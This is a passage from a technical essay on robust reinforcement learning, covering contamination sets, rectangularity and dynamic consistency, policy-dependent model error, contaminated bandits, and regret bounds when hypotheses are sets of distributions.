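| 0.10 | 0.891 | 9 steps |

However patient the agent is, its horizon stays below 1/ε, or 20 steps at ε = 0.05.

Planning under a contaminated model can make an agent less cautious. Suppose that servicing a machine costs 1 now and prevents a breakdown that would cost 10 in 50 steps. With γ = 0.99 and no contamination, the breakdown has a present cost of 6.05, so the agent services the machine. With ε = 0.05, the present cost falls to 0.47 and the agent skips the service. The furthest breakdown that the agent would act to prevent drops from 229 steps away to 37.

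The reason is the same as for single choices, where contamination did not change the ranking of actions that share the same worst outcome. Here the agent can end up in the worst state after any action, and in the worst case this happens after 20 steps on average. A precaution that takes longer than that to help will probably be too late.

A shorter horizon can still help in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a simulated car race with constraints on slow driving and on driving at the edge of the track. They assumed a fail state that gives zero reward and that the agent never leaves, so min V is zero and contamination is equivalent to a smaller discount factor. They trained agents with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, then changed the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering.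 The agents with smaller discount factors satisfied more constraints, and under some steering changes they also scored better on the main objective. A plausible explanation is that the consequences of driving errors in a race appear within a few steps, unlike those of a skipped service.

Wang and Zou's own experiments should be read the same way. Their robust Q-learning algorithm estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward plus γ times a weighted average of the value of the state the agent reached (weight 1 − ε) and the lowest value of any state (weight ε). It converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor, and in the experiments it collected much more reward than ordinary Q-learning when the training model was wrong. But ordinary Q-learning with discount factor γ(1 − ε) would converge to an optimal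 policy for the same robust problem, so a fair test has to include it.

### Sets that make the agent careful

The equivalence holds only if ε is the same for every state and action and if contamination can lead to any state. Relaxing either condition lets the penalty depend on the action.

For example, suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 50, while a gamble leads to a state worth 60 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1. No state is worth less than 0. The table gives the lowest expected value of the next state when the values of the states are held fixed, with ε = 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

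| Set of transition probabilities | Safe action | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nominal model only | 50 | 54 | Gamble |
| Contamination, any next state | 45 | 48.6 | Gamble |
| Total variation, any next state | 45 | 48 | Gamble |
| Subtractive (no probability above 1.1 times its nominal value) | 50 | 53.4 | Gamble |
| Contamination within the action's own possible next states | 50 | 48.6 | Safe |
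| Contamination with ε = 0.01 for the safe action | 49.5 | 48.6 | Safe |

Unrestricted contamination multiplies both nominal values by the same factor, here 0.9, so the gamble remains the better choice at every ε below 1. Total variation lowers the gamble's value slightly more because it can also take probability away from the good outcome, but the choice changes only above ε = 0.4. When an action's result is certain under the nominal model, the total-variation and contamination sets are identical, so total variation leads to the same bad decision about servicing the machine.

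Under the subtractive set, a transition with probability one keeps that probability, so the horizon keeps its full length and the agent services the machine. Sets that bound the ratio between true and nominal probabilities have the same effect. As with single choices, neither kind of set protects against an outcome to which the nominal model gives probability zero.

*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses sets confined to each action's possible successors, as in the fifth row. These sets make the agent avoid actions with a bad possible successor, but the analyst must know which successors are possible. An ε that varies with the state and action doesn't require this knowledge. It penalizes actions that the analyst understands poorly, which is closest to what people usually mean by caution, but it requires a separate judgment for each action.

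Researchers nevertheless often use the uniform version because it is simple. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers in sampling. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes it with a known ε.

### When a minimax plan stays minimax

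In all these models, nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. A set with this property is rectangular, since it is a Cartesian product of one set per state. Without rectangularity, a plan that is minimax at the start can stop being minimax later.

In a slightly simplified version of an example by Grand-Clément, one unknown number p between 0 and 1 governs two states. In state A, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In state B, the agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a bet with an expected reward of 2p − 1. An agent that starts in B chooses the safe action, because the bet loses 1 if p = 0.

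Now suppose that the agent must make a plan before learning whether it will start in A or B, with even odds. Playing safe in B guarantees nothing, since A also pays nothing if p = 1. Betting in B half the time has an expected reward of

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is, and no plan guarantees more. The bet is a hedge, because B pays well exactly when A pays badly. But if the agent then finds itself in B and works out the minimax action again, the hedge no longer has anything to offset and the agent plays safe.

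Dynamic consistency requires that an agent never want to abandon its plan in this way. Epstein and Schneider (2003) found the sets of distributions that ensure it for maxmin agents. In their sense, a set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' conditional distributions after it. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) cites their result that rectangular sets and dynamic consistency go together. The reason is that the lowest expectation then splits into stages:

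lowest expectation of f = min over m of Σ m(B) · (lowest expectation of f given B),

where m runs over the possible distributions of the next observation B. If some other continuation had a better guarantee after B, the agent could put it into the plan without lowering the guarantee anywhere else. As long as every m gives B positive probability, this would improve the whole plan, so the original could not have been minimax.

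Adding the missing combinations makes any set rectangular. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if it uses the smallest such enlargement and then conditions every member on the evidence. The enlargement does not change the conditional probabilities after each observation.

### What rectangularity costs

In Grand-Clément's example, the enlarged set lets p be 1 in state A and 0 in state B. The agent plans to play safe in B and keeps to that plan, but its guarantee falls from ¼ to 0. If p is the same in both states, the agent has given up a hedge that would have guaranteed it ¼.

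Enlarging the set also removes dilation, but it makes the agent more cautious from the start. In the earlier example with two independent events and ε = 0.1, a maxmin agent using the original set would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A occurs, but only 41 cents after learning whether B occurred. With the enlarged set, the agent would pay at most 41 cents even before learning about B.

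The rectangular model becomes more pessimistic as the number of steps grows. If an analyst instead contaminates the distribution of whole runs, about one run in twenty goes wrong at ε = 0.05. The rectangular model contaminates every transition separately, so only 0.6% of 100-step runs avoid contamination, which accounts for the short horizon. If the worst possible run is equally bad with or without the service, an agent whose model contaminates whole runs compares a service cost of 1 with an expected saving of 0.95 × 6.05 = 5.75, and services the machine.

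Contaminating whole runs causes a different problem once the agent updates. As with the eleven coin tosses, contamination may account for nearly all the probability that remains after a long history. The agent then considers almost only the worst case and abandons a plan that looked sensible at the start.

Learning can also become useless if nature chooses again at every step. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent returns to the same fork every second step. One road leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the good road never changes, the agent can pick a road at random once, see where it leads, and take the right road from then on. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 49.3. If nature can swap the roads before each visit, the agent can do no better than pick at random every time, which reduces the expected discounted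 reward to 24.9.

The main reason for accepting these drawbacks is computational. Grand-Clément shows that, for general sets, even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. In the construction, only one state gives a reward, and the worst case is the one in which the agent returns there as rarely as possible. Finding it would determine whether a graph has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is a well-known hard problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only rectangular sets allow a step-by-step solution in full generality. Other methods can still solve special cases. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, let all the transition probabilities depend linearly on a smaller set of uncertain factors, so an error in one factor affects many states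 together. Under a further assumption, they can compute an optimal policy efficiently.

### Errors that depend on the policy

Huber's statistician cannot make a reading bad by choosing one estimator over another. An agent's choices, by contrast, determine which of the model's errors it meets. Wang and colleagues derive an exact formula for this. If a policy's value is v under the model and v* in reality, then

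v − v* = Σ d(s)e(s) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy really spends in state s, and e(s) is the amount by which the model's transition probabilities misjudge what follows from s. The same model can therefore be excellent for one policy and useless for another.

An agent might use a model of travel times to choose among 100 routes. The model correctly predicts 30 minutes for 99 of them. It predicts 20 minutes for the last, which takes 60 because a bridge is closed. If past drivers spread themselves evenly over the routes, the model is wrong on 1% of their trips, and its average error is 0.4 minutes. A policy that minimizes predicted time takes the last route every day, so the model is wrong by 40 minutes on every trip.

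Unlike adaptive contamination, this doesn't require an adversary who reacts to the agent. The closed bridge stays the same, and the agent seeks out the route across it because the error makes that route attractive. An error rate measured on past data can be multiplied by at most the largest ratio of new to old frequency for any situation, which is 100 here.

Setting ε = 0.01 because the model was right on 99% of past trips does not help. If no trip can take longer than 60 minutes, the worst-case expected time is 20.4 minutes for the last route and 30.3 for each of the others, so the agent still takes the last one. The 1% is an average over past trips, but ε has to be large enough for each route separately, and for the last route only ε = 1 includes the true distribution. The agent would avoid that route if it set ε above 26% there, perhaps because few drivers had used it, and kept ε at 1%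 elsewhere.

Some guarantees in learning theory tolerate a wrong model if it is close to the truth everywhere, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) observe in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realistic approximations "often break down outside of particular regions". An agent that can keep trying routes would at least discover the closed bridge after one trip, but no amount of experience corrects some other errors.

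### Bandits with contaminated rewards

A multi-armed bandit is a decision process with a single state. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one of K arms and sees a random reward. Its regret is the expected shortfall in total reward compared with always pulling the best arm. With uncontaminated rewards, good algorithms keep the worst-case regret to the order of √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

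Now let each observed reward come from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε, while the regret still counts clean rewards. Suppose clean rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, and one of two arms has mean 0 and the other mean 2b, where b is the worst bias of the median (0.066 at ε = 0.05). The neighborhoods of these two distributions share a member. If both arms' observed rewards follow that shared distribution, the agent cannot tell which arm is better. The number of times it pulls the first arm then has the same distribution whether that arm is better or worse, so the regrets in the two cases add up to 2bT, and at least one of them is bT or more.

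| Rounds | Unavoidable regret at ε = 0.05 | √(2T), for comparison |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 660 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 66,000 | 1,414 |

A simple rule comes within a factor of about two of this limit. Before each round, the agent adds to each arm's median reward the bias b and a margin w for random error, where w shrinks like 1/√n after n pulls, and then pulls the arm with the highest total. With high probability, the total for the best arm is at least its true mean, and the total for the chosen arm is at most its true mean plus 2b + 2w. The loss in a round is therefore at most 2b + 2w, and summing over all rounds gives a regret of at most

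2bT + a term of order √(KT log T).

The rule eventually settles on the best arm if that arm leads by more than 2b, but if the lead is smaller, even unlimited pulls may not reveal which arm is best. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) addresses the related task of finding the best arm rather than limiting regret along the way.

As in estimation, the unavoidable error is larger if the agent knows only a bound on the variance of clean rewards. With many states, the error also accumulates, so an undetectable error of 0.066 in every reward changes a policy's value by up to 6.6 at γ = 0.99. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) gives an algorithm for the many-state problem with near-optimal guarantees against an adversary who corrupts a fraction of the observed rewards.

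### Regret when each hypothesis is a set

Wang and Zou's agent trains on data from the nominal model to prepare for a contaminated world that it has not yet seen, whereas Appel and Kosoy's agent learns in the uncertain world itself. Each of its hypotheses assigns to every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, depending on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, a household robot can assign ordinary probabilities to how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do.

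For a hypothesis M, let f(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a over its set. The regret over T rounds is

T · max f(a) − expected total reward,

in the worst case over every nature that obeys M. The benchmark is the best guarantee that M offers, not the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it partly because regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode in robust decision processes.

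Because of this benchmark, regret can vanish here even though it could not in the contaminated bandit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best arm has a nominal mean of 0.7, and 5% contamination affects the rewards the agent actually receives. The guarantee is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than T will average at least 0.665 per round, apart from a vanishing term. In the worst case it still loses the other 0.035 per round, but this loss doesn't add to regret because the benchmark already deducts it.

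Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one set may contain another. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis does about as well as the highest guarantee among the true ones. If nature turns out to be harmless, a narrower hypothesis with a higher guarantee may be true, and the agent benefits without knowing in advance that it is true.

Their algorithm repeats three steps:

- An estimator predicts the distribution of outcomes for each action.
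- The agent chooses its action at random, with probabilities that keep its expected shortfall small against every hypothesis that roughly agrees with the predictions.
- It sets aside hypotheses whose accumulated disagreement with the predictions has become too large.

The estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if that hypothesis is true and the predictions keep falling outside its set. Another bettor profits if the predicted rewards are too high, because a prediction can lie inside a true hypothesis's set and still overestimate the reward. The market sets its predictions so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can profit forever, so the predictions can't remain far from a true hypothesis or too optimistic. For N hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true one is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, which is close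 to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to two problems. In robust linear bandits, which Kosoy had studied in 2024, each hypothesis is a vector with Z coordinates. It requires the distribution of outcomes to satisfy certain linear equations and leaves everything else to nature. The regret is at most of order

Z(1/S + 1)R√(WT),

up to logarithmic factors. Here W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values, S measures the angle at which the allowed set meets the boundary of the space of all distributions, and R plays the role of a condition number. Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² in place of Z. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or outcomes, but both become weak if the angle is very small.

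The second problem is a robust decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where T counts episodes. The new bound is of order H√(S³AT), again up to logarithmic factors, compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) in earlier work. One factor of H in the older bound comes from allowing larger total rewards. After adjusting for that, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 5 actions, that threshold is 50 million episodes, so the improvement is mainly in how the bound grows with T.

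All these guarantees assume that the agent knows how outcomes translate into rewards, and that at least one of its hypotheses is true in every round. The second assumption is weaker than the usual one, because a true hypothesis may leave most of the world undescribed. It still fails if nature's behavior falls outside every set, as when an agent allows for 1% contamination on a route with a closed bridge. The result for decision processes also requires that, under at least one of nature's permitted strategies, the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode is at most 1.

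Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for decision processes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T. An efficient method with that rate exists for two-player zero-sum games, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's move. Here that move is nature's choice of distribution, and the agent sees only the outcome.
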